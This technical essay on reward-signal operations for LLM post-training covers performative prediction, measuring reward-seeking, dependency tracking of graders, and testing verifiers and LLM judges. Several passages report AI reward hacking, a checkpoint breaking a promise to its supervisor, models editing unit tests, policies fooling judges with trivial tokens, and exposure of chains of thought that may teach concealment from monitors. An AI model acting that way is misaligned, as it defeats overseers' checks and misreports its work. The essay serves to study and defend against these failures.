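*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews operational practice for reinforcement learning, cites a case in which a reward's effect seems to depend on the grader used with it. Adding a reward for using visual evidence made reward hacking worse when a program graded answers by checking for keywords, but a corresponding reward helped when the grader was a model that can read images. The two settings may have differed in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that the grader mattered. Still, no one could have predicted both results by testing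 the visual-evidence reward alone.

### Performative prediction

The nearest existing theory is performative prediction, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed for models that influence the outcomes they predict. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They replace the fixed distribution D with D(θ), the data that result from using the model with parameters θ. The quantity to minimise becomes

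E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

θ appears in both places in this formula. The researchers note that reinforcement learning can be treated as a special case, in which the policy determines the states and actions in the data.

Teams usually respond to shifting data by retraining. In the paper's example, a model with one parameter predicts the flips of a biased coin, and its predictions change the bias. Suppose the true effect without the model is 0.2 and the strength of the feedback is also 0.2. Supervised learning on data from before the model's release sets the parameter to 0.20. Retraining on the data that this model produces gives 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.24, the next round gives 0.248, and the values settle at 0.25. The model is then performatively stable, meaning that retraining on its own data would return the same model. But the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces has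 a parameter of 0.33.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with no flat parts) and a small change to the model changes the data by a small enough amount. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports that the convergence results now extend to neural networks, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence for a broad class of online learning algorithms.

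Stability does not guarantee quality, though. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable point converge on the point with the highest loss. By analogy, a flat reward curve shows that training has settled, but the policy may have settled on bad behaviour.

The theory leaves out much of what makes a reward stack difficult. The bank eventually learns whether the borrower repaid, but in post-training the grader's score is often the only outcome on record, and it may be wrong. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This is reasonable for rollouts on a fixed set of prompts, but not for votes on a released chatbot, because users' habits change, or for scores from an LLM judge, because its provider may replace it. The basic framework has a single loss, so it cannot represent interactions between rewards. *Incentive-Aware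 Machine Learning* (2025) adds that the theory assumes a smooth response to the model and leaves out the goals of the people responding.

### When the policy learns about the grader

A policy may also learn what its graders look for. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to cover deliberate manipulation of the proxy, because their models were too weak for it. Recent models can reason explicitly about grading, as when Claude Mythos Preview began to write notes to a reviewer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, which the study calls reward-seeking. Ordinary scores cannot reveal reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike as long as the grader rewards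 what the developer wants.

The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and similar documents. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader prefers some feature of the output and that another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. In the companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they call the resulting difference the grader gap:

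grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader prefers it − rate of the feature when the other authority prefers it

The opposing authority is essential because a model that had learned only that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt that style, assuming that users like it too. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise that it was being tested.

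They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They first used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the grader gap grew during training, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and uncertain on the other two.

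They then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the work only by using it. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time after seeing documents that said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time after seeing documents that said it rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so most of its gap came from the honesty documents, which largely stopped it from breaking its promise.

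To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the correct authority every time. On the other three evaluations, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly toward the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the unit tests. For one coding style, the first model's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The second model's was 15 points, compared with 2.

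The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the added fine-tuning may have changed more than beliefs. The result still exposes a gap in the production checks. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about a grader, even though the researchers changed no grader. If ordinary training teaches a policy similar beliefs, its behaviour can change while the reward stack's code, prompts and weights stay the same. A good score on a held-out evaluation is also weaker evidence if the policy behaves well only when it expects to be graded.

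### What stays fixed

Teams already validate and monitor production systems with feedback. Recommenders and ad rankers shape their own training data, and fraudsters adapt to the systems that detect them. Post-training differs partly in the degree of feedback. A recommender influences people who also have tastes of their own, and their reactions take time to reach the training data. In post-training, the policy generates every response that the graders score, and its next update follows directly from those scores.

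Training changes how often the policy writes different kinds of responses, so any figure that averages over rollouts can go out of date, even though much of the reward stack stays fixed. A verifier's code does not change when the policy does, and a frozen reward model will give a stored response the same score tomorrow. A preference label collected last month is still a valid record of people's judgment about the two responses they compared.

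This suggests testing whether each check's reference value stays valid when the policy changes. The reference value is whatever the check compares its measurement with, such as a label, a threshold or an earlier average. One way to test this is to recompute the value with rollouts from a later checkpoint and see whether it changes.

| Check | Reference value | Valid after the policy changes? |
|---|---|---|
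| Run a verifier on stored responses | Known correct verdicts | Yes |
| Compare a reward model with human preferences | Labels already collected | Yes for those pairs, but the accuracy may not hold for new rollouts |
| Compare current rollouts with early ones | Typical length at the start of training | No, because training may be meant to change it |
| Stop training at a target reward | A total that once indicated good answers | No |

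If the answer is no, the team needs fresh judgments of current rollouts to set a new reference value. A check that passes this test can still miss an effect of the combined rewards. In the run that Yuan and colleagues describe, the correctness, format and length rewards could each have scored every stored response as intended, while their sum led the policy to give short wrong answers.

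## Recording what each reward signal depends on

A frozen reward model will keep giving a stored response the same score only if its weights and input text stay the same. A team can confirm this by tracking dependencies. This is a sensible first check because it needs no training run, and because nobody can interpret a test of a grader without knowing which version was tested.

The work produces an inventory of every reward signal, with its inputs and settings. It also produces a lineage graph that connects each signal to the models, data, prompts and code it depends on, and to everything that later uses its scores.

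### The inventory

The table below describes an invented stack with one reward model, one LLM judge and one verifier. M is a pretrained language model with public weights. M-Chat is an assistant that M's developer fine-tuned from M and sells through a hosted interface.

| Field | Helpfulness signal | Clarity signal | Correctness signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader and version | Reward model R3, fine-tuned from M | M-Chat, June version, with judge prompt J5 | Checker program V7 |
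| Sampling settings | None | Temperature 0, one call per rollout | None |
| Data behind it | Preference set P2, 60,000 pairs | None added by the team | Answer key K1 |
| Who or what labelled the data | M-Chat | Not applicable | Two maths teachers |
| Fields it may read | Prompt, final answer | Prompt, final answer | Final answer, answer key |
| Prompts it scores | General | General and maths | Maths |
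| Weight | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gating | None | On maths prompts, counts only if the answer is correct | None |
| Owner | Preference team | Writing team | Maths team |
| Uses of its scores | Run 12; filter for fine-tuning set F4 | Run 12 | Run 12 |

Gating lets one signal count only when another meets a condition. It should have its own row because it creates a dependency that doesn't appear in the weights. For example, clarity might count only when checker V7 accepts the answer. If V7 wrongly rejects "80.0" where the answer key has "80", a rollout with a clarity score of 0.8 loses one point for correctness and another 0.4 for clarity. The writing team could then spend a long time looking for a fault in the judge when the error is in V7.

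A name like "the June version" is too vague for a file that the team controls. The usual solution is to record a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character changes. For a judge, the team should hash the instructions after the code has filled in the template. Otherwise someone can edit the rubric that the template pulls in without changing the hash.

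The training code should write as much of the inventory as possible when a run starts, since people tend to record what they meant to run. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an experiment planned around NVFP4, a 4-bit number format that makes a model smaller. The software supported NVFP4 only on newer chips than the ones available, so the run used another 4-bit format, NF4, but kept the NVFP4 label. Anyone relying on that label would have credited the result to a format the experiment had not tested.

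The last two rows are harder to fill in automatically. The owner is the person or team who must approve a change to the grader. The list of uses goes out of date as soon as another team copies a file of scores, a problem Sculley and colleagues call undeclared consumers. One remedy is to keep the scores behind an interface where users must enter the run or dataset they need the scores for, which is then added to the list when they read them.

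Filters and evaluations belong in the inventory too, even though they produce no reward. An inventory for the GPT-4o update would have listed user votes twice, as a reward and as an A/B test metric. A reviewer could then have asked how much the test added to what the reward already measured.

### From the inventory to a graph

A team can build the graph in five steps:

1. Make a node for every version of a model, dataset, prompt, program and training run.
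2. Draw an arrow from each node to anything that uses it or derives from it.
3. For each reward signal, follow the arrows backwards until they end, and list every node on the way. These are the signal's ancestors.
4. Compare the lists for each pair of signals and note any node that appears in both.
5. Follow the arrows forwards from each signal to find the runs and datasets that its scores have influenced.

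The team in the example describes helpfulness and clarity as independent. The graders have different owners, and one is a trained reward model while the other is a prompted judge. Working backwards gives these lists:

| Signal | Direct inputs | Further back |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | R3 | M, P2, M-Chat, the older policy that wrote the responses in P2 |
| Clarity | M-Chat, J5, V7 through gating | M, K1 |
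| Correctness | V7 | K1 |

The helpfulness and clarity signals both depend on M and M-Chat. R3 started from the same pretrained weights as M-Chat and was then trained on M-Chat's preferences. If M-Chat favours a confident tone, R3 probably does too. The policy could then be rewarded twice for the same tone, and the team could mistake the graders' agreement for independent confirmation.

How much this matters depends on how often the two graders make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly approves 10% of bad answers. Both will approve 1% of bad answers if their mistakes are independent, and 10% if they make exactly the same mistakes. The graph shows which pair of graders the team should test, but to find where the true figure falls between 1% and 10%, the team has to run both graders on the same labelled responses.

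The result also depends on how far back the records go. If the team had recorded R3 and M-Chat but not their base model or the source of the preference labels, the two lists would have had nothing in common. Even complete internal records can miss a connection, because two base models from different developers may have been trained on much of the same web text, and two groups of annotators may have followed similar guidelines. If the lists do not overlap, the team has therefore recorded no common ancestor, but this does not establish independence.

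### When the judge changes

A hosted judge can change while its name in the team's configuration file stays the same. The provider may replace the model, add a hidden instruction or alter the software that runs it.

Verma reports a case that shows how large such an effect can be, although it involved neither a judge nor a hosted model. The team was using speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a small draft model propose tokens that the main model accepts or rejects. In an early run, the main model accepted about 28% of the proposals. In a later run with the same two models but a newer version of the software, it accepted about 0.05%, and no error message appeared. The comparison doesn't prove that the software update caused the drop, because the exact launch settings of the early run were lost. Verma concludes that a team should record the launch command and the exact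 software version with every result. Freezing a judge's weights on the team's own machines therefore removes one cause of change, but changes to the surrounding software could still affect its scores.

In GRPO, the damage from a new judge version depends on how it changes the scores. If it scores every response 0.2 higher, total reward rises by 0.1, because the clarity signal has a weight of 0.5. The rise looks like progress on a chart, but it cancels out when GRPO computes the advantages.

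A change halfway through a group is worse. For example, the old version might score each of four equally good rollouts 0.6, and the new version might score each 0.8. If each version scores two of them and the other signals are tied, the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The update then favors two rollouts only because the new version scored them, and does so as strongly as if they were better. A provider that gradually moves traffic between versions could cause this for hours.

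To guard against changes in a hosted judge model, a team can request a dated version, if the provider offers one, and log any version identifier returned with each score. Sending all rollouts in a group to the judge together makes it less likely that different versions will score them. The team can also keep a probe set, a fixed collection of responses outside the training data, and have the judge rescore it every day to check for changes.

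An unchanged judge may give the same response different scores, so the team first needs to know how much its scores normally vary. If repeated scores for one response have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two daily averages over 100 responses has a standard error of about 0.014. A shift of 0.05 in the average would be 3.5 times that, which is large enough to detect easily. The team should also compare scores response by response, because a new version of the judge that scores the 50 shortest responses 0.1 higher and the 50 longest 0.1 lower would leave the average unchanged but push the policy toward shorter responses.

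When the judge changes, the new version gets its own node in the graph, which records the training step at which that version came into use. The team can then decide whether to resume training from the last checkpoint before the change.

### When a grader receives the wrong text

The inventory's row for permitted fields matters most when the policy writes out its reasoning before it answers. A grader that scores this reasoning rewards the policy for making it look good. Developers also read the reasoning, or have other models read it, to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. If training has taught the policy to leave certain thoughts out, this monitoring will miss them.

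Some developers score reasoning on purpose, as DeepSeek did with its safety reward model. The inventory has to state whether each grader is meant to score reasoning, so that readers can tell a design choice from an error.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes the error that exposed the model's chains of thought to the reward code in some training environments and, in some cases, to preference models. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, which came from using a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. Anthropic writes that it does not otherwise train against chains of thought, except that filters with access to them had screened some of the fine-tuning data.

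The company does not know whether the error significantly changed how the model reasons, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason without writing its thoughts down, or to keep a secret while it works. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task without detection, the success rate in transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos. This rise doesn't show whether the error had an effect, because Mythos is also more capable overall and the same error had affected its immediate predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. In another test, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance on maths problems, which suggests that it was not hiding information in its choice of words on those problems. However, most of the areas the error affected were unlike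 maths.

Redwood Research points out that the error went unnoticed for a long time, and that an earlier, smaller one had already exposed reasoning near the end of Opus 4.6's training. A fault of this size is easy to find by reading what the graders receive. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 50 logged grader inputs has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. Reading one logged input from every environment would be better, since the fault was in particular environments. For an error that affected one episode in a thousand, a 95% chance of finding it would require a random sample of about 3,000 inputs, so a program should scan every input for rare faults.

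Restricting what each grader receives is more reliable than checking samples of its input. The ML Test Score includes a test for rules about which inputs a model may use, such as a ban on using a person's age, and recommends enforcing these rules in code because developers try many inputs while experimenting. In a reward stack, a small program between the rollout and the graders can enforce them by passing each grader only the fields on its list. The team can test this program by planting a random string in the reasoning and searching every grader's logged input for it.

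Comparing scores is a worse test than searching the inputs. The verifier that takes the last number in a response and compares it with 80 would nearly always give the same score with or without the reasoning included, because the answer comes last. The fault would show only when the policy wrote "80" in its reasoning and then left the answer blank. The verifier would then award full marks for no answer, and the policy could learn to stop giving one.

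OpenAI has since proposed a rule of this kind. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should need safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would be modeled on the safety case, a structured argument from evidence used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration for AI. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines include keeping the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring. They also recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, for instance in write-once storage. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. To support a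 claim that no grader sees the reasoning, a safety case would need something like the inventory, along with logs of the graders' inputs.

### When rollouts become training data

A reward's effects can outlast the training run that used it. The goblin habit probably persisted through fine-tuning data made from rollouts. Anthropic describes a longer chain for Mythos, which learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier models. Those models had learned the same way from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic says this is the main indirect incentive it knows of for Mythos to make its reasoning look a certain way, but it doesn't estimate how much of the old incentive's effect remains.

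In the invented stack, the helpfulness reward model R3 scores the rollouts of run 12. The team keeps the highest-scoring rollouts as fine-tuning set F4 and fine-tunes the policy on them before run 13. If the team drops the helpfulness reward from run 13, R3 still influences the result, because the policy has already learned to imitate responses that R3 scored highly. Comparing run 13 with and without the helpfulness reward would therefore understate R3's contribution.

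The same rollouts might also go to annotators, whose preferences train the next reward model, R4. This creates a feedback loop, since each reward model shapes the policy that supplies data for the next one. The graph has a separate node for each version, so it records the loop as a chain from R3 through run 12 and its rollouts to R4. A team that finds a bias in R4 can follow the chain back and check whether R3 had the same bias.

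To trace what a reward signal depends on, every stored rollout needs an identifier linked to the prompt, the policy checkpoint, the grader versions and the scores they produced. Any dataset that copies the rollout's text must also copy the identifier, because text exported without it can't be reliably traced back to those records.

When a reward turns out to be faulty, the identifiers allow a different search from the one OpenAI ran for creature words. Suppose F4 has 200,000 examples, of which 30,000 come from rollouts scored by the faulty reward and 1,200 contain a known verbal tic. Deleting the 1,200 would leave any other tics in place, while deleting all 30,000 would remove more of the reward's influence but also a lot of good data. A better first step is to compare the 30,000 with the other 170,000 and look for words or habits that are unusually common in the 30,000, which could reveal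 a tic that nobody has reported.

Lineage records help only if someone searches for the source of a problem in time, and for GPT-5.5 the search came too late. A list of everything that used the Nerdy reward's rollouts would have shortened the investigation once it began, but someone would still have had to suspect that reward.

A signal can also influence training through people's decisions. Anthropic does not train directly on its monitors or alignment audits, but it acts on their findings and acknowledges that these therefore inform training indirectly. To limit this influence, when a monitor or audit finds a problem, Anthropic builds a separate, simple evaluation for it, tests fixes against that evaluation, and takes the training data for the fix from a third source. A complete graph would include an arrow from the audit to the fix, labeled with the decision that connects them. Such arrows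 are the easiest to leave out because no file passes from one system to the other.

### Manifests and metadata stores

Teams don't need special software to begin. Verma attaches a run manifest, a short text file, to every checkpoint and every reported number. The printed example records:

- the exact revision of the model, and the versions of the training software
- hashes of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and of the chat template, which formats a conversation for the model
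- the training algorithm, how it averages the loss, and the settings for the penalty on drift from the reference model
- the dataset and its filter, the random seeds, the evaluation script and the file of raw results

Each field is included to help prevent or explain a particular failure. The hash of the chat template, for example, reveals when training and evaluation format the same conversation differently, which can distort a score without causing an error. Verma claims that when a result fails to reproduce, comparing two manifests can replace days of investigation. This claim rests on one author's experience with small training clusters, and the book doesn't measure the time saved. The logic is sound, however, as long as the manifest records whatever changed.

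The example manifest would often be incomplete for a reward stack because it has no field for the reward code, the judge's version or the judge's prompt. The omission is understandable in a book about rewards that programs compute, but it means two runs with different graders could have identical manifests. Adding the rows of the inventory table would supply most of the missing fields.

Each manifest describes a single run, so following a reward across several runs means opening many files. Pipeline metadata stores, such as Google's open-source ML Metadata, keep the records of many runs in one database and link each output to the step that produced it and to that step's inputs. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides a general vocabulary for such links, with terms for things, the activities that use or produce them, and the people or organisations responsible. Both can represent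 a judge prompt or a verifier, but the team still has to define the fields specific to rewards, such as gating and the parts of a rollout that a grader may read.

Good records also make it easier to change a grader safely. Breck and colleagues describe checking a rewrite of data-processing code by training one model with the old code and one with the new, then confirming that the two models are identical. This requires deterministic training, which they concede is often unattainable. A team changing a verifier can skip the training, run the old and new versions on the same stored rollouts, and examine every score that differs. This tests only the kinds of response in storage, so the comparison should include recent rollouts as well as old ones.

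This upkeep takes effort, which is a reason to have fewer signals. Breck and colleagues consider an input's additional upstream dependencies, and the instability they may bring, when judging whether the input is worth keeping. By that standard, a reward signal may be worth removing if it adds little but relies on a hosted judge, a shared rubric and another team's preference data.

### What a path in the graph means

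A lineage path shows that one thing could have influenced another, but not whether it did. Anthropic could report which environments had the error, what share of episodes it affected and which other models had trained with it. With complete lineage records, a team could answer these questions in minutes. But Anthropic remains uncertain whether the exposure changed the model's reasoning.

The graph also doesn't show whether two signals interact. It would look the same whether GPT-4o's flattery came from an interaction or from the thumbs reward alone, because the same signals would have fed the same policy in both cases. Only measurements of the trained models could distinguish the two explanations.

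The policy itself is the largest gap in the dependency graph. Every reward signal feeds into the policy, and the policy writes every response, so the graph links every reward to every behaviour. It therefore can't show which reward caused a particular behaviour. For example, the goblin habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt through the model's shared weights, and the graph has no entry for that spread.

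Lineage can still help a team decide which pairs of signals to test first. A stack with 12 signals has 66 pairs, more than most teams could test by retraining, so it is reasonable to start with pairs that share a base model or a source of labels. But a team that tested only those pairs could miss serious problems. Rewards for correctness, format and length, like those that went wrong in the run Yuan and colleagues describe, can all come from short programs that share no model or data.

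## Testing each grader before training

Once the inventory fixes the version of every grader, the team can test each one. A grader needs ordinary software tests, and because its verdicts are sometimes wrong, the team also needs to measure its error rates, as it would for a model. Breck and colleagues ask for tests of all the code that computes a model's inputs. They warn that bugs in this code are almost impossible to detect once they enter the data, especially if they are in both the training and test data. A verifier that scores both the training rollouts and the final evaluation has this problem, because accepting wrong answers raises both scores.

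### Unit tests with known answers

A unit test gives the grader a response whose correct verdict is known and checks what comes back. The verifier for the train problem takes the last number in a response and compares it with 80. A few minutes of testing would turn up several faults:

| End of the response | Correct verdict | Verifier's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "80.0 km/h" | Accept | Accept |
| "180 km/h" | Reject | Reject |
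| "80 km/h, or about 50 mph" | Accept | Reject |
| "80 km/h, since 240 / 80 = 3" | Accept | Reject |
| "I doubt that it is 80" | Reject | Accept |

Published verifiers make similar mistakes. *TinyV* (2025) traces most rejections of correct answers to ordinary words in the response or the reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a rule that rejected 0.028672 when the reference answer was 448/15625, the same number written as a fraction.

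A verifier's settings matter as much as the choice of software. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. One of these studies tested four configurations of widely used maths verifiers on rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. The share of rewrites accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, depending on the configuration. The same study found a setup that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. A team would find that error only if its tests included large numbers.

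The reference answer should go through the verifier too. Before training on programming problems for *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) confirmed that every reference solution passed its own unit tests. This check takes little effort and catches bad tests. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, language models wrote new tests to repair weak ones, and 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

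For a reward model or an LLM judge, the equivalent is a set of response pairs in which people agree that one response is clearly better. The grader should score the better response higher.

### Edits that should not matter, and edits that should

A team can also test a grader without knowing the correct score, by editing responses in ways that shouldn't affect the score. For the clarity judge, such edits include renaming a variable, turning a bulleted list into a comma-separated one, or adding a polite opening. The team scores each response before and after the edit and averages the change in score. If a polite opening raises the score by 0.05 on average, the policy will probably learn to write polite openings.

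Rewording a response is a particularly useful edit. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. Rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained in training, which means that much of the gain depended on wording.

A judge that gives every response 0.7 would pass all of these tests, so the team should also make some edits that ought to lower the score, such as deleting a step from the explanation or changing a digit in the result.

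### Empty, truncated and malformed responses

Policies produce a lot of broken text, especially early in training. Graders need to give it a low score, but some LLM judges do not. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. Their policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution", which the judge kept accepting even though it had the reference answer.

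They then tried ten empty or trivial responses on a range of judges and five sets of questions. On one set covering many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the words "Thought process:" alone as a correct answer 67.0% of the time, compared with 28.9% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 4. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted them only 11.7% of the time, so a bigger judge is not always safer. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several calls, did not reliably help. Training a judge on 20,000 extra examples, each the first sentence of a solution labeled "no", reduced its false-positive rate on the ten responses to nearly zero.

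In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a broader version of this test with 13 kinds of adversarial answer, including stray symbols, gibberish and text asserting that the answer is correct. One small maths model accepted 77.9% of answers of one kind. Verifiers that output a verdict directly were much harder to fool than those that wrote out their reasoning first, perhaps because an adversarial answer can steer the reasoning.

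For a verifier that runs code, the list should include a response with no code, a program that never finishes, and one that exits before the tests run. The team also has to decide what reward the stack assigns when the grader itself crashes.

### Repeatability

To measure how much a judge's scores vary from call to call, the team can score each of 200 rollouts five times with the settings planned for training, then compute the standard deviation of each rollout's five scores.

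Whether that figure is acceptable depends on how far apart the rollouts in a group usually are. Suppose two rollouts deserve scores of 0.6 and 0.7, and the judge's scores vary around these values with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the variation is normal and independent, the judge will rank the worse rollout higher about 24% of the time. Averaging four calls per rollout cuts this to about 8% but takes four times the compute. Averaging reduces only the random part of the error, so a bias toward long answers, for example, would remain.

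Programs can be unrepeatable too. A unit test with a time limit may pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one.

### Two error rates and the share of rewards that are wrong

A grader can accept wrong answers or reject right ones, and a single accuracy figure combines both errors. The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect rollouts that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct rollouts that it rejects. People measure both rates by labeling rollouts by hand without seeing the grader's verdict.

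A grader with a low false-positive rate can still produce a large share of wrong answers among those it rewards. Suppose the policy writes 1,000 rollouts on hard problems and 5% are correct. The grader has a false-positive rate of 2% and no false negatives. It accepts all 50 correct rollouts and 19 of the 950 incorrect ones, so about 28% of the 69 rewarded rollouts are wrong. The grader's accuracy is 98.1%, but a grader that rejected everything would have an accuracy of 95%.

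In general, with p as the share of correct rollouts:

wrong share of rewards = FPR × (1 − p) / [FPR × (1 − p) + (1 − FNR) × p]

| Correct rollouts | Wrong share of rewarded rollouts (FPR 2%, FNR 0) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 7% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 1% | 66% |

GRPO amplifies these errors on hard prompts. If none of eight rollouts is correct and the grader accepts one by mistake, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. At a false-positive rate of 2%, with independent errors, the grader accepts at least one wrong rollout in about 15% of the groups that have no correct answer.

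Measuring such a low rate takes many labels. If people label 300 incorrect rollouts and the grader has accepted none of them, the true false-positive rate could still be 1%. If 5% of rollouts are correct, about 16% of the rollouts the grader rewards would then be incorrect. A random sample of 300 rollouts would contain only about 15 correct ones, too few to estimate the false-negative rate. The team should therefore sample accepted and rejected rollouts separately and weight the results by how common each verdict is.

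Breck and colleagues recommend checking quality on each important slice of the data, with a limit such as 5% error for every slice, because an average can hide a failure. Problem difficulty is an obvious way to slice rollouts. In Gupta and Joshi's review, one verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter.

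### What studies of verifiers have measured

Rule-based verifiers usually fail by rejecting correct answers, while LLM judges more often accept wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tested rule-based verifiers on 8,000 responses to maths problems. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and its labels closely matched human annotators' labels on a sample. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but on average they recognised only 86% of the correct answers. They missed more correct answers when the responses came from stronger models.

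The paper with the rejected decimal compares a rule and an LLM judge on 500 responses. The rule made 52 false negatives and no false positives, whereas the judge made 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. The paper reports the judge's false positives as 33.6% of all 500 responses. If half of the responses were incorrect, the judge's false-positive rate as defined above would be 67%. Anyone comparing published rates has to check which denominator each paper used.

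Huang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with different verifiers. It averaged 55.0 on six maths benchmarks when trained with a rule-based verifier alone. It averaged 57.3 with a hybrid verifier, in which a small language model rechecked every answer the rule rejected, but training took 25.7% longer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise finds that a strong model-based verifier matters most when the answers are hard to check.

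The researchers then fine-tuned the small model to verify answers better. Among the responses the rule had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) rose from 68% to 73%. But it was a worse source of reward. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards rose increasingly far above GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long gibberish, and the run eventually collapsed. This weakness had not shown up in the accuracy test, but it did show up in the test with adversarial answers, where fine-tuning had raised the model's acceptance of misleading opening phrases from 21.7% to 35.0%.

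### When errors do little harm

Some studies find that training tolerates frequent grading errors. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and, with a set probability, inverted every test result in a group of rollouts. At rates up to 20%, the trained model scored within one percentage point of a model trained without errors. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could exceed one point.

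Inverting all the results in a group reverses its advantages. If 20% of groups are inverted, their updates cancel those of another 20%, leaving 60% of the signal on average. Inverting the results of individual rollouts did more damage, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864 at a rate of only 10%.

Gupta and Joshi give a general formula for errors that depend only on whether the response is correct. Apart from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, they multiply the average learning signal by

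J = 1 − FPR − FNR

The grader in the example has a J of 0.98, so the signal is almost intact even though 28% of the rewards go to wrong answers. A correct rollout always earns the reward and an incorrect one earns it only 2% of the time, so the policy still does better by being correct.

That holds only while the 19 false positives share no feature that the policy can learn to reproduce. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the case where they do in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, training small models on sums of decimal numbers with deliberately faulty verifiers. When one verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the policy stopped improving early. When another accepted any response containing "python", the policy began to write code that it could not run and then make up the result, and its accuracy fell to near zero.

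False negatives were much less harmful. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The model trained more slowly but still improved.

A smaller fault in the verifier did more damage than a larger one. Training stalled when the verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the true value. Accepting errors on only one side is a strictly smaller fault, but it gave a worse result, probably because it taught the policy to aim too high or too low. So after counting the false positives, the team should read them and look for a shared feature, such as ending in a code block. False positives that share a feature are much more worrying than the same number of unrelated ones.

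### Do offline scores predict the trained policy?

The ML Test Score requires evidence that a model's offline metrics correlate with its effect in the live product. For a grader, the offline metric is its accuracy on labelled responses, and the effect is the quality of the policy trained with that grader.

The usual offline test for a reward model is a benchmark such as RewardBench or its successor, RewardBench 2, which check whether the model gives the best response the highest score. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of maths, coding, translation and chat, with a reward model they describe as state of the art on both benchmarks as the only source of reward. Llama's score fell from 60.5 to 11.3 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 41.2 to 7.8 on a set of Python problems. When GPT-5 judged the responses during training instead, the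 GSM8K score rose from 60.5 to 72.0.

The collapse in the GSM8K score may overstate how much ability the policy lost. On a harder set of maths problems, the same policy's score fell only from 49.8 to 47.6. A model that could no longer do arithmetic would have fallen further, so the policy may have started writing its GSM8K answers in a format that the scoring program could not read. The benchmark did not predict the collapse, whichever explanation is right.

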